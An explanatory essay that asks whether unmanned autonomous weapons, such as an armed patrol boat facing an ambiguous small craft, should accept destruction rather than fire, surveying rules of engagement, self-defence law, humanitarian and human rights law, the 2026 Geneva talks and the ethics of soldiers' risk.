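# Should autonomous weapons accept their own destruction rather than fire when a threat is ambiguous?

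## Rules on opening fire, and the proposal for machines

Armed forces issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and how their members may use force. These rules generally let people shoot first if they reasonably believe an attack is imminent. Sometimes that belief is wrong and they kill someone harmless. Militaries now also field autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and often have nobody aboard. Because a machine has no life to lose, one proposal would give these weapons a stricter order than soldiers get. When a threat is ambiguous and only the machine is in danger, it would have to hold fire, even though it could be destroyed if the threat turns out to be real.

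An armed patrol boat with nobody aboard might be guarding coastal water when a small boat carrying four people turns toward it and approaches fast. The patrol boat hails them by radio and gets no answer. They may be fishermen with a broken radio, smugglers trying to get past, or attackers with explosives below deck. These look much alike from a distance, and waiting for a better view leaves less time to stop an attack.

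### What a crew may do

US crews operate under standing rules of engagement that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, with long passages blacked out. The rules allow a crew to fire in self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force that has already begun. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which the crew has to infer from behaviour before any attack. Under the rules, "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and people at any level may make the judgement on the facts they have at the time.

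Other forces use similar rules, and the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) sets out a version that any country can use. Its test for hostile intent is a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent, and it requires both the capability and the intention to attack. The signs it lists include aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, closing within weapon range and failing to respond to queries or warnings. The four people in the small boat already show two or three of these signs, as would a fisherman in a hurry, and Cole and colleagues warn that no checklist settles the matter. The US rules include the same warning, but their examples for ships are blacked out, so outsiders cannot see how the US Navy judges a fast small boat. Slightly more of the part on aircraft is public. Commanders should consider how hard identification is, whether civilian aircraft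 are present, and whether the aircraft might be in distress.

Before firing on the small boat, the crew can call it again, use lights or a horn, point the fire-control radar at it, or fire warning shots if their orders allow. They can also change course and speed and watch whether the boat follows. This may be the most informative step, since a boat heading for its nets has no reason to turn with them. US rules call for a warning and a chance to withdraw "when time and circumstances permit". The Sanremo version allows force only when gentler alternatives have run out, are unavailable or would not be enough. Force must also be proportionate, which in self-defence means no more in nature, duration and scope than the threat requires, though it may exceed what the attacker uses. If the boat keeps coming, the crew can probably open fire, and the rules would cover them even if the four people aboard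 turned out to be fishermen, so long as the crew reasonably believed they were a threat.

Positive identification applies once a competent authority has declared a force hostile. US troops may then attack its members on sight, without a hostile act or hostile intent, but they must be reasonably certain that the people in front of them belong to that force. Nobody has that certainty about the four people in the boat, so the crew can judge them only by their behaviour.

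Rules on opening fire also distinguish individual self-defence, in which sailors protect themselves, from unit self-defence, in which a commander protects the whole unit and other friendly forces nearby. The US rules treat individual self-defence as part of unit self-defence, so a unit commander may order sailors not to fire in their own defence. The commander's authority to defend the unit is firmer because it is an obligation as well as a right. Cole and colleagues record that some countries let higher authority limit unit self-defence too, while others treat it as a right but not an obligation. Colonel Gary Corn criticised the US arrangement in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, where he called for recalibrating the standing rules and treated force in military operations as an exercise of public authority.

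So militaries already sometimes order people to hold fire under threat, even when they could die obeying. In *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), US military lawyers describe rules of engagement as a framework that combines law, national policy and the needs of the mission. A government can forbid shots that the law would permit, and commanders can tighten the rules they receive but cannot loosen them. A special rule for machines would be one more restriction of this kind. Whether a boat with nobody aboard has any right of self-defence to restrict is a separate legal question.

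No public evidence shows that the United States replaced the 2005 instruction in 2025 or 2026, but governments usually classify the rules for actual operations, so a change could have gone unnoticed. Other parts of US policy changed publicly. In September 2026 the United States stayed away from a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in combat, an effort it had co-founded, as Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*. In June the White House ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

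### The strict hold-fire rule

Under the proposal, a machine may not use lethal force against an ambiguous contact merely to save itself. An ambiguous contact is a person, vehicle, vessel or aircraft that may be about to attack but has not been shown to be hostile.

The rule restricts only lethal force. The patrol boat may still sound its horn, shine a light, change course, return to base or use other non-lethal means. It may also fire warning shots if its other orders permit them. The restriction ends when the threat is no longer ambiguous. If the four people start shooting, that is a hostile act, and the ordinary rules apply again. The words "merely to save itself" leave room for a human-life exception, which lets the machine fire earlier when the suspected attack threatens people. The exception would apply if a crewed ship were a short way behind the patrol boat, because explosives that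 got past the machine could kill sailors.

The hard case is when the small boat is itself the weapon. The hostile act is then the explosion, so the patrol boat is destroyed before the rule allows it to fire. Better drafting cannot remove this problem. Anyone who supports the rule has to accept that some attackers will exploit it and that some machines will be lost to people a human crew would have stopped.

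People easily confuse the hold-fire rule with other proposals about armed machines, most obviously a ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) noted in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, just before governments were due to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. A ban would take such weapons out of service, whereas the hold-fire rule assumes they are in service and governs one kind of shot. Someone could favour a ban and still want the rule for any machines that remained in use.

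Requiring human approval for each shot is a different kind of rule, because it settles who decides but not what they should decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several standards for human involvement: 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control", Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for appropriate levels of judgment and care. An operator ashore, watching the four people on a screen, could satisfy a demand for human approval and still authorise a mistaken shot to save an expensive boat. A boat could also follow the hold-fire rule with its radio link jammed and no person involved. The rule would make sense for a remotely operated boat too, because its operator is as safe from the small boat as an autonomous machine's owner is.

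Under the proposal, the patrol boat could still attack an enemy vessel that it had orders to attack and had positively identified, return fire, or shoot to protect people, and there would be little reason to arm a machine that could do none of these.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known source of the proposal is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who also designed software meant to restrain armed robots. His article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, drawn mainly from a 2009 book, gives six reasons why robots might one day behave better in battle than soldiers do. The first is that robots could act conservatively when identification is uncertain, because they do not need to protect themselves. Arkin argues that self-preservation need not be their foremost drive, or a drive at all, and that a commanding officer can sacrifice them without reservation. The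 other reasons are better sensors, freedom from anger and fear, resistance to the human habit of fitting new information to an expected story, faster handling of information, and the chance that a robot in the ranks would report abuses.

Arkin would let a commander sacrifice the machine when that is "needed and appropriate". The strict hold-fire rule would require the machine to accept destruction rather than fire when a threat is ambiguous, even if the commander would prefer to keep it. That goes further than Arkin's proposal and needs its own argument.

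One attraction of the claim is that it only requires a machine to detect reliably when it cannot tell fishermen from attackers. The machine does not have to tell them apart better than a sailor can, which Arkin counted among the unsolved problems. Detecting uncertainty reliably is still demanding, because a system that confidently mistakes fishermen for attackers will detect no ambiguity and will not hold fire.

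Most of Arkin's evidence, however, concerns the other reasons. The article relies on a 2006 survey by the Surgeon General's Office of soldiers and Marines in Iraq, in which about 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking someone or needlessly damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. The survey did not count the people whom frightened soldiers shot by mistake, which is the number the hold-fire rule would have to reduce.

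Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, took the idea a little further and argued that machines could accept far more risk for the sake of noncombatants than people can, and use that freedom to find out whether someone is hostile. The patrol boat could approach the small boat and inspect it, which few officers would ask of a crew. But Arkin wanted to confine such weapons to narrow missions, alongside soldiers, in high-intensity wars between states and not in counterinsurgencies, and favoured a moratorium until researchers knew whether the benefit was real. These limits fit poorly with the hold-fire idea, because ambiguous contacts are most common where civilians and fighters mix, and Arkin would largely keep the machines out of those places.

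The US government made a related argument to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018. Its paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), lists five ways new technology could spare civilians, the last of which is reducing the need for immediate fire in self-defence. Troops in contact with an enemy have to respond at once, which leaves little time for precautions. If a ground robot or a remotely piloted aircraft scouts ahead, the troops can stay farther back and exercise "tactical patience". The paper also describes sensors that trace incoming fire to its source, such as the Boomerang system, which uses microphones to locate gunfire in under a second. It adds that automatic guns can shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells, which gives troops more time to think.

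This is a weaker claim than Arkin's. In the US version, people hold their fire because they are somewhere safe, and the paper doesn't address what the robot may do when it is itself under threat. A government could accept the whole paper and still program its patrol boat to save itself by shooting the four people. The paper also gives examples of equipment but no casualty figures for this benefit. It was an advocacy document, and it ends with a call to encourage such technologies instead of stigmatising or banning them.

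### Armed autonomy in late 2026

Weapons that find their own targets are not new. The same United States paper describes the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, which can use its own radar to lock on to its target after launch; a bomb whose submunitions detect and attack tanks; and the land-based Phalanx gun, which defends bases against rockets and mortars.

More recent systems have attacked people without a human picking the individual target. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, ten autonomous Ukrainian drones struck a field near Bakhmut about two years ago and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first such deaths. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that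 the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

The hold-fire rule would have changed none of this. An attack drone of this kind destroys itself in a successful attack, so it has no survival to protect, and a mortar shell is not an ambiguous contact. The rule matters for machines that are meant to return, such as armed boats, ground vehicles, and aircraft that release a weapon. Outsiders cannot establish whether any US vessel in service can decide alone that four people in a small boat mean harm. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through, or would go through, the department's review of autonomous systems.

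That review comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It took effect in January 2023, replacing a version from 2012, and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design and testing to use. It forbids no particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements instead and was "not a major policy change". The central requirement, which First Amendment Watch quoted in its coverage of the coming revision, is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. "Appropriate" is open to wide interpretation, and it does not mean that a person approves each shot. The directive also has guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. The 2023 rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart that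 officials must follow before approving a weapon, and a working group to oversee the process, though Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

As of the end of 2026, it is unclear whether the department has updated the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews. NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the deadline fell in early September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early December. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and asked for an update to the existing definitions.

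On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will use these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for building it. Any new rule on opening fire would also depend on whether programmes follow it. In October a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, some of them for target recognition, do not always adhere closely to the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

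## What the law lets a machine do to save itself

The unmanned patrol boat has no life to defend and no rights of its own, so any right to shoot to defend it belongs to the state that owns it. How far that right extends depends on whether the state is in a crisis, at war or doing police work.

International law does not forbid the strict hold-fire rule in any of these settings. Self-defence is a right that states may decline to use, and the rule's exception for human life leaves room for any duty to protect people. It is less clear whether the law already requires the rule. In police work, the law requires more restraint than the rule does. In a crisis it probably requires part of the rule, and in war lawyers could argue either side. A US commander might also need new orders from someone senior to exempt uncrewed boats, because the standing rules oblige commanders to defend their units.

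### A crisis before war

Suppose two neighbouring countries are close to war but not yet fighting, and the patrol boat's owners think the small boat may belong to the other side. The UN Charter bans force between states, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state claiming self-defence must show that it faced an armed attack, that force was necessary because gentler means had failed or had no chance of working, and that the force it used was proportionate. Each of these conditions is harder to meet when only a machine is at risk.

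The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as an "armed attack", which excludes "mere frontier incidents". The United States holds that any unlawful use of force counts. William Taft, a former State Department legal adviser, argued that states forced to wait for a grave attack would eventually respond with more force. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the court considered US attacks on Iranian platforms, made in response to a missile that hit a tanker and a mine that struck a US frigate. It found the evidence against Iran insufficient but did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could be an armed attack. Neither judgment dealt with an uncrewed vessel.

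In *Life, Liberty, and Property?*, the US Navy lawyer Lucianna Stamper (2021) found little precedent for treating the loss of property alone as an armed attack. States that use force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council. In their letters between 1945 and 2018, states often mentioned destroyed property, but always alongside a breach of territory or a danger to life. The United States departed from that pattern in January 2020, when it called Iran's destruction of a Global Hawk drone an armed attack. Stamper agrees that the loss of an unmanned system can sometimes qualify. She reasons that a military craft represents its state wherever it goes, and that states may defend their ships on the high seas. She also cites *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, whose experts accepted that significant damage to property could be enough.

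Stamper then limits the right through the requirement of necessity. The greater a state's interest in a machine, the stronger its case for using force to protect it, so the case is stronger for a boat that carries secret equipment or is vital to a mission than for a cheap one. But a state that fires before the enemy does must also show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and few machines are irreplaceable. She therefore recommends that states agree not to use anticipatory self-defence when only unmanned systems are at risk, except for "on-the-spot" defence against an attack that is about to land. In a footnote she allows for a machine so important that losing it would endanger the country, such as an unmanned aircraft carrier.

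The usual legal test for firing before being attacked comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers think even this test allows too much. Yoram Dinstein would let a state intercept an attack only once the enemy had committed itself in an apparently irrevocable way. Most lawyers accept something close to Webster's test. Read strictly, it is narrower than the standing US rules of engagement, under which an imminent threat need not be immediate. An autonomous patrol boat programmed with those rules could therefore fire too early to meet Webster's test. It would also fail the test if it fired while it could still turn away, because it would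 still have a choice of means.

Nathan Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, argued that even a threat that passes the *Caroline* test may not justify firing. Force in self-defence must be proportionate to the attack, and states use machines partly because losing one is less serious than losing a sailor. If an attack threatens only the machine, and firing back would endanger people, proportionality "may require the autonomous system to hold its fire". Based on this and related arguments, Leys proposes a firing rule for swarms that closely resembles the strict hold-fire rule, including the exception for human life.

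The "may" in that sentence matters because Leys concedes that other experts could disagree. The Tallinn group assumed that an attack on "property or persons" can be an armed attack. Leys replies that the group seems to have taken this assumption from the law on fighting wars, where military equipment is an ordinary target, and that the law on starting wars is stricter.

A more serious difficulty is how to measure proportionality. Leys compares the harm on the two sides. Stamper asks how much force is needed to end the threat, which she says is how states mostly approach it. By her measure, killing four attackers to stop them from sinking an empty boat could be proportionate if no lesser force would stop them. Leys also appeals to necessity, arguing that a threat to a machine alone may not call for as much force as a threat to people. This argument supports his conclusion better, and it brings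 him close to Stamper, who relies on necessity to rule out firing early.

Stamper's approach and the strict hold-fire rule still differ about the last few seconds before impact. Stamper would let an unmanned system use its own weapons against an immediate threat, after warning shots if time allows. She thinks this is very unlikely to be disproportionate because it may only mean destroying an incoming missile. Destroying a missile kills nobody, but the small boat is a harder case because it has four people aboard. Under her approach, the patrol boat could probably fire just before the collision if the attack was real, while the strict hold-fire rule would forbid that shot.

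Heather Roff went much further, arguing that a state defending itself with autonomous weapons can never meet the proportionality requirement. Machines cannot die, so their owner has less reason to stop fighting, and a fair assessment has to include all the harm that a longer war would foreseeably do. Leys replies that this is philosophy, not law. Lawyers compare the force and the damage on each side, and they do not repeat the assessment throughout a war.

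Roff also argued that when a fight threatens only machines, the defender can appeal only to damaged property, and that American courts do not let people kill to protect property. Leys answers that domestic criminal law does not govern states. For example, Leys says, the laws of war permit some mistaken killings that domestic law does not. The general point is sound, but the example is poor because it comes from the law on fighting wars, which Leys had just faulted the Tallinn experts for carrying over into the law on starting them. Many domestic systems also excuse a reasonable mistake in self-defence.

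A mistaken shot puts the state at greater legal risk than the crew. If the four people turn out to be fishermen, the standing US rules protect sailors who reasonably believed otherwise, but their government has no such protection under international law. In *Oil Platforms* the court called the test of necessity "strict and objective". In the Nicaragua case it held that force must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, which it cannot be if there was no attack. Leys, relying on earlier work by David Linnan, concludes that a state can expect to be responsible when its weapon fires in mistaken self-defence, however reasonable the mistake.

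Leys expects autonomous weapons to make this standard even more objective. Investigators can ask a sailor what she saw and why she fired, but they can't get a comparable account from a complex AI system. The burden of proof also falls on the state that claims self-defence, and an expendable weapon may destroy the evidence. Leys's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives into enemy radars. If a Harpy attacked because it detected a threat, and no other unit recorded the same signals, the proof would be lost. A state whose patrol boat waits until it is attacked has a much better case afterwards, as long as the boat sends its recordings ashore before it sinks.

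A government could also try to escape responsibility by blaming a malfunction and paying compensation without accepting moral blame, an arrangement that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls a "war tort". Or it could deny that the machine's act was an act of the state. Leys understands why a government might do this in a crisis, because it gives both sides a way to back down, but notes that it is hard to reconcile with the widely held view that commanders answer for their autonomous weapons in war. The court in the Nicaragua case distinguished between sending fighters and supplying weapons, and Leys thinks it is unclear whether a shot that no human ordered would be an armed attack that entitles the victims' government to strike back.

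In a crisis, a state may be able to legally justify a last-second shot to save its boat if the attack proves to have been real. The state bears all the legal risk of being wrong, which is high when the contact is ambiguous. For earlier shots, the law already comes close to requiring the hold-fire rule.

### Armed conflict

Once the two countries are at war, international humanitarian law governs how they fight. It lets soldiers attack enemy combatants who threaten nobody, even sleeping ones, unless they have surrendered or are incapacitated by wounds or sickness. If the patrol boat has reliably identified an enemy vessel, firing on it does not have to be justified as self-defence, so the hold-fire rule matters only when the identification is in doubt.

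The main treaty here is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It defines an attack as any violence against the enemy, even in defense. A shot the patrol boat fires to save itself is therefore an attack, and all the usual limits on attacks apply to it.

One of these limits is the presumption of civilian status, which requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, as the four people would if they were delivering explosives. The presumption does not require certainty. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the test as whether, in the circumstances, there are "sufficient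 indicators to warrant an attack". It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who is helping the enemy loses civilian protection, but one who wants to sell the weapons keeps it, and a camera may not be able to distinguish them.

A 1907 Hague convention gives fishermen in small coastal boats some extra protection, as *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) notes. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, and the Pentagon used to deny in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. In 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

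The presumption applies equally to crews and machines, but they differ under the duty to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances, including "humanitarian and military considerations".

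The definition leaves unclear whether the attacker's own safety is one of those considerations. The Pentagon's manual includes risk to one's own forces among the relevant factors, along with the time and money required. Critics object that this lets soldiers shift danger onto civilians, an objection based partly on moral duties to accept risk. The dispute can determine whether a crew must keep watching the small boat before firing, since waiting another minute is physically possible but could get them killed.

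Much of the dispute disappears when nobody is aboard. Even on the Pentagon's reading, there are two possible reasons to count the attacker's risk. One is that sailors' lives matter, which does not apply to an empty boat. The other is that a navy needs its boats to win. That still applies, but the commander is now weighing equipment against the lives of four people who may be civilians. Under either reason, waiting is feasible for the machine in cases where it would not be for a crew. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, so waiting is required in those cases.

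This is a good argument that the law requires an unmanned boat to wait longer than a crewed one, but it does not establish the whole strict hold-fire rule, because military considerations still count. If the patrol boat is the only thing watching a harbour entrance, its loss could let a later attack through, and a commander could reasonably decide that waiting to be sunk is not practicable. The strict rule allows for that only if the danger to people is close enough to trigger the human-life exception.

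The ICRC does not discuss the attacker's own risk, but part of its paper supports the argument for waiting. It says that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a weapon that lets a person intervene would spare civilians, the commander may have to use it. The same reasoning could favour unmanned boats, although the ICRC does not say so. A navy with both crewed and unmanned boats might have to send an unmanned one into waters full of fishermen, because it could wait for a better look without risking a crew. This would hold only if the navy had programmed the boat to wait.

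The ICRC is sceptical, however, that a machine could judge people well enough to apply such rules. An autonomous weapon's users have to decide before activating it whether every strike it might make would be lawful. The ICRC doubts that anyone can write civilian status or surrender into a target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers a strike. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may produce similar readings. The hold-fire rule would require fewer of these judgements because it would remove most shots in self-defence. The human-life exception would bring some of the judgements back, since the machine would have to recognise a threat to people.

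The value of the machine can matter even when the attackers' identity is certain. If the attackers had forced two fishermen to come along, the patrol boat's owners would have to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the "concrete and direct" military advantage of firing. This is the proportionality rule for attacks in war, which is separate from the proportionality rule for self-defence. Saving a boat that the navy can replace is a modest advantage, so the law might still forbid the shot, even though the hold-fire rule covers only ambiguous contacts.

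The law of war is more forgiving of mistakes than the law that governs a crisis. Leys notes that it allows for mistaken killings if the attackers did their best to limit harm to civilians. So if the four people were fishermen, investigators would ask what the navy knew and what it did to find out more. A log showing that the machine fired to protect itself when it had time to keep watching would be damaging evidence against the navy.

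### Policing and peacetime patrol

Most navies are at peace most of the time, and their patrol boats meet smugglers, poachers and fishermen. Human rights law governs these encounters, and its standard for killing is much stricter than the law of war's. Under the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, police may shoot people only to counter grave dangers such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. The principles are not a treaty, but the European Convention on Human Rights is, and protecting property is not among the few purposes for which it allows state agents to use lethal force.

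An unmanned boat is property, however expensive it is, so Roff's point that people may not kill to protect property is correct here, although it had limited force between states.

The strict hold-fire rule is too weak for police work because it ends once there is a hostile act. If four smugglers started shooting at the empty boat, the rule would let the boat shoot back, but human rights law would not allow it to kill them, because their bullets endanger nobody. On police duty, the boat needs a broader order that forbids lethal force in its own defence even when the attack is certain. The order could keep the exception for protecting human life, but only when the threat to life is imminent, as the police standard requires.

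It can be hard to know which body of law applies. Four people with explosives might be criminals, insurgents or agents of a hostile state, and the navy may not find out which until afterwards. Governments also disagree about how far their human rights obligations extend abroad. The United States has long maintained that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights does not bind it outside its own territory, so a US patrol boat off a foreign coast might operate under looser rules than a European one beside it.

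### Is an unmanned boat a warship?

The boat's legal status affects what it may do before any question of shooting arises. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only warships, military aircraft and other authorised craft on government service may exercise powers such as boarding a suspect vessel on the high seas. In wartime, the power to capture merchant ships belongs to warships. The convention defines a warship as a ship of the armed forces that bears its country's marks, is commanded by a commissioned officer and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline.

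*International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* concluded that it was not yet clear whether unmanned craft are ships under the convention, and that even if they are, they are unlikely to be warships. It added that this does not necessarily make their use unlawful in peace or war. Stamper is more favourable to the navies, pointing out that nothing in the definition of a warship expressly requires the officer or the crew to be aboard, so some unmanned vessels could arguably qualify.

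The US Navy claims sovereign immunity for its unmanned craft, which means other states may not arrest, search or inspect them. When China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, the United States protested and China returned it within days. Immunity helps a government demand its property back, and it supports Stamper's view that an attack on the craft is an attack on the state. But it does not authorise anyone to kill people who interfere with the craft. Even if lawyers agreed that the patrol boat was a warship, it would have to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality before firing on the small boat.

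### The ICRC's proposal and the UN talks

New treaty rules could make much of this argument unnecessary. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC asked states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and radars. They would operate within limits on time, area and number of strikes, in places without civilians, and with a person able to step in where feasible. The ICRC says most armed forces already do something close to this, mainly using such weapons under human supervision against targets such as missiles and radars.

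Under these proposals, the patrol boat could not choose on its own to fire at the four people. It also could not fire at their boat, because a fishing boat is not military by nature, even when filled with explosives. The patrol boat would have to hold fire even if it was in danger. The human-life exception would disappear too, so a crewed ship behind the patrol boat would depend on a human operator, or on its own guns, to stop the attack. The strict hold-fire rule would still be useful on remotely operated boats, which the proposals do not cover.

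The UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have not produced such a treaty. In 2019 the convention's members affirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They have paid less attention to the law on starting wars. Leys found that position papers from the United States, Russia and China in 2017 and 2018 did not consider how that law applies to autonomous weapons, and neither did the Pentagon's 2012 directive on them.

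The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called on states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. At the review conference in Geneva that November, the convention's 128 member states could not agree even to begin negotiations, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both had been removed from the text by 3:30 a.m. on the last night. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

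Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a setback that lets Russia or the United States veto any later move to binding rules. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), also reports that experts will keep drafting until 2028 and that the conference left them to recommend whether the text should be binding. None of these accounts mentions a decision on whether a machine may kill to save itself. For now, any hold-fire rule stricter than existing law will have to come from national orders.

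## Whether a machine's survival can justify killing

Existing law leaves part of this decision to governments, so a government needs a moral reason to give up shots that it might be allowed to take. The basic argument is short:

1. Soldiers who are unsure whether someone is about to attack may shoot because their own lives are at stake.
2. A machine with nobody aboard has no life at stake.
3. So the soldiers' permission to shoot does not pass to the machine.

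The conclusion covers only the permission that soldiers have. Firing on the four people might still be permissible for another reason, for example if sailors elsewhere depend on the patrol boat.

### Why soldiers may shoot when unsure

A crew that kills four fishermen by mistake has killed people who did nothing to make themselves fair targets. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake makes such a killing permissible or merely excuses it, but both sides appeal to the danger the sailors thought they were in. A sailor safe on the quay who shot the same four people to save an empty boat would have a much weaker defence.

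David Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, explains part of the difference. People can prefer their own lives to a stranger's without believing that their lives are worth more. Luban notes that this personal reason no longer applies when a third party decides, such as an officer at headquarters writing rules of engagement. A third party always writes a machine's orders. The programmers and commanders who decide when the patrol boat may fire are not aboard it, so they cannot appeal to a preference for their own survival.

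Soldiers' lives may also deserve protection for reasons an officer at headquarters can share, since soldiers are citizens, many are conscripts, and their side needs them in order to win. Israeli and American thinkers have disputed how much danger soldiers must accept for civilians, and their dispute shows how much these reasons matter.

### How much risk soldiers owe civilians

In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin published principles for fighting terrorists. As Luban summarises them, an army should give civilians under its control priority over its own soldiers, but give its soldiers priority over civilians in territory it does not control. Kasher and Yadlin's main reason was that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", and in Israel often a conscript, so the state must justify every danger it sends that soldier into.

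The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that an army must take equal care of all the civilians its attacks endanger. They imagined Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, capturing an Israeli kibbutz, where Israeli troops would have to accept some risk to spare Israeli hostages. They then replaced the hostages with American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, and finally Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah had brought in as human shields, and argued that the troops should not take less care in any of these cases. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality*, which criticises their view, calls it the "as-if" thesis because it requires armies to treat foreign civilians as if they were their own.

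Kasher and Yadlin answered in The New York Review of Books that their principle depended on who controlled the territory, not on nationality. They also argued that soldiers can accept burdens for the sake of civilians without accepting danger, and said that in Gaza the previous winter the army had dropped leaflets and made more than 150,000 warning phone calls. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people are too old or sick to leave, or have nowhere to go, and that finding out who has stayed usually puts soldiers at risk. After the political scientist Shlomo Avineri called equal care for enemy civilians "preposterous", Margalit and Walzer narrowed their claim, saying that a state need not protect foreigners from every threat but must limit the risks it imposes on them itself.

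Most of this dispute concerns bystanders near a known enemy, whereas the four people in the small boat may themselves be the enemy. The historian Zeev Sternhell described a case closer to the boat's in a letter printed with Avineri's. In January 2009 Israeli tank shells hit the home of a Gaza doctor, Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, and killed three of his daughters and a niece. The defence ministry said troops had suspected figures on the third floor of watching them and directing sniper fire. Sternhell blamed a policy of taking no risks with soldiers' lives, under which the commander fired without knowing whether the figures were militants or members of the household. If the force facing the house had consisted entirely of machines, the figures would have looked just as suspicious, but no soldier's life would have depended on acting at once.

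Luban mostly agrees with Margalit and Walzer. He compares the extra risk that a tactic puts on civilians with the risk it spares soldiers, and illustrates this with Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards had orders to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding, and he shouted a warning first in case there were civilians inside. Luban supposes that shouting gave Richards a 50 percent chance of injury if Germans were there, while silence was certain to kill or injure any civilians. Silence would then put twice as much risk on the civilians as it spared Richards. But if only one occupied cellar in ten held Germans, his risk from shouting was 5 percent, and the ratio was 20 to 1. (It is 18 to 1 after allowing for the cellars that held no civilians.)

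Luban concludes that soldiers must not put more risk on civilians than they spare themselves, because all lives have equal worth. He thinks military honour may require more of them, particularly when the danger to civilians comes from the soldiers' own weapons. But while a 5 percent chance of death or injury may be fair to ask of Richards, he thinks 50 percent is probably too much. Margalit and Walzer agree that soldiers need not take suicidal risks.

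Removing the soldier changes both sides of the dispute. Kasher and Yadlin's strongest reason was that the state owes its soldiers protection as citizens, but there is no citizen aboard the patrol boat. A later letter to The New York Review of Books argued that professional soldiers accept the chance of death as part of their job but conscripts do not, a distinction that doesn't apply to machines. Luban's limit on what an army can ask no longer applies either, because it exists for the soldier's sake. A commander can order a machine to take a suicidal risk, and the strict hold-fire rule is such an order.

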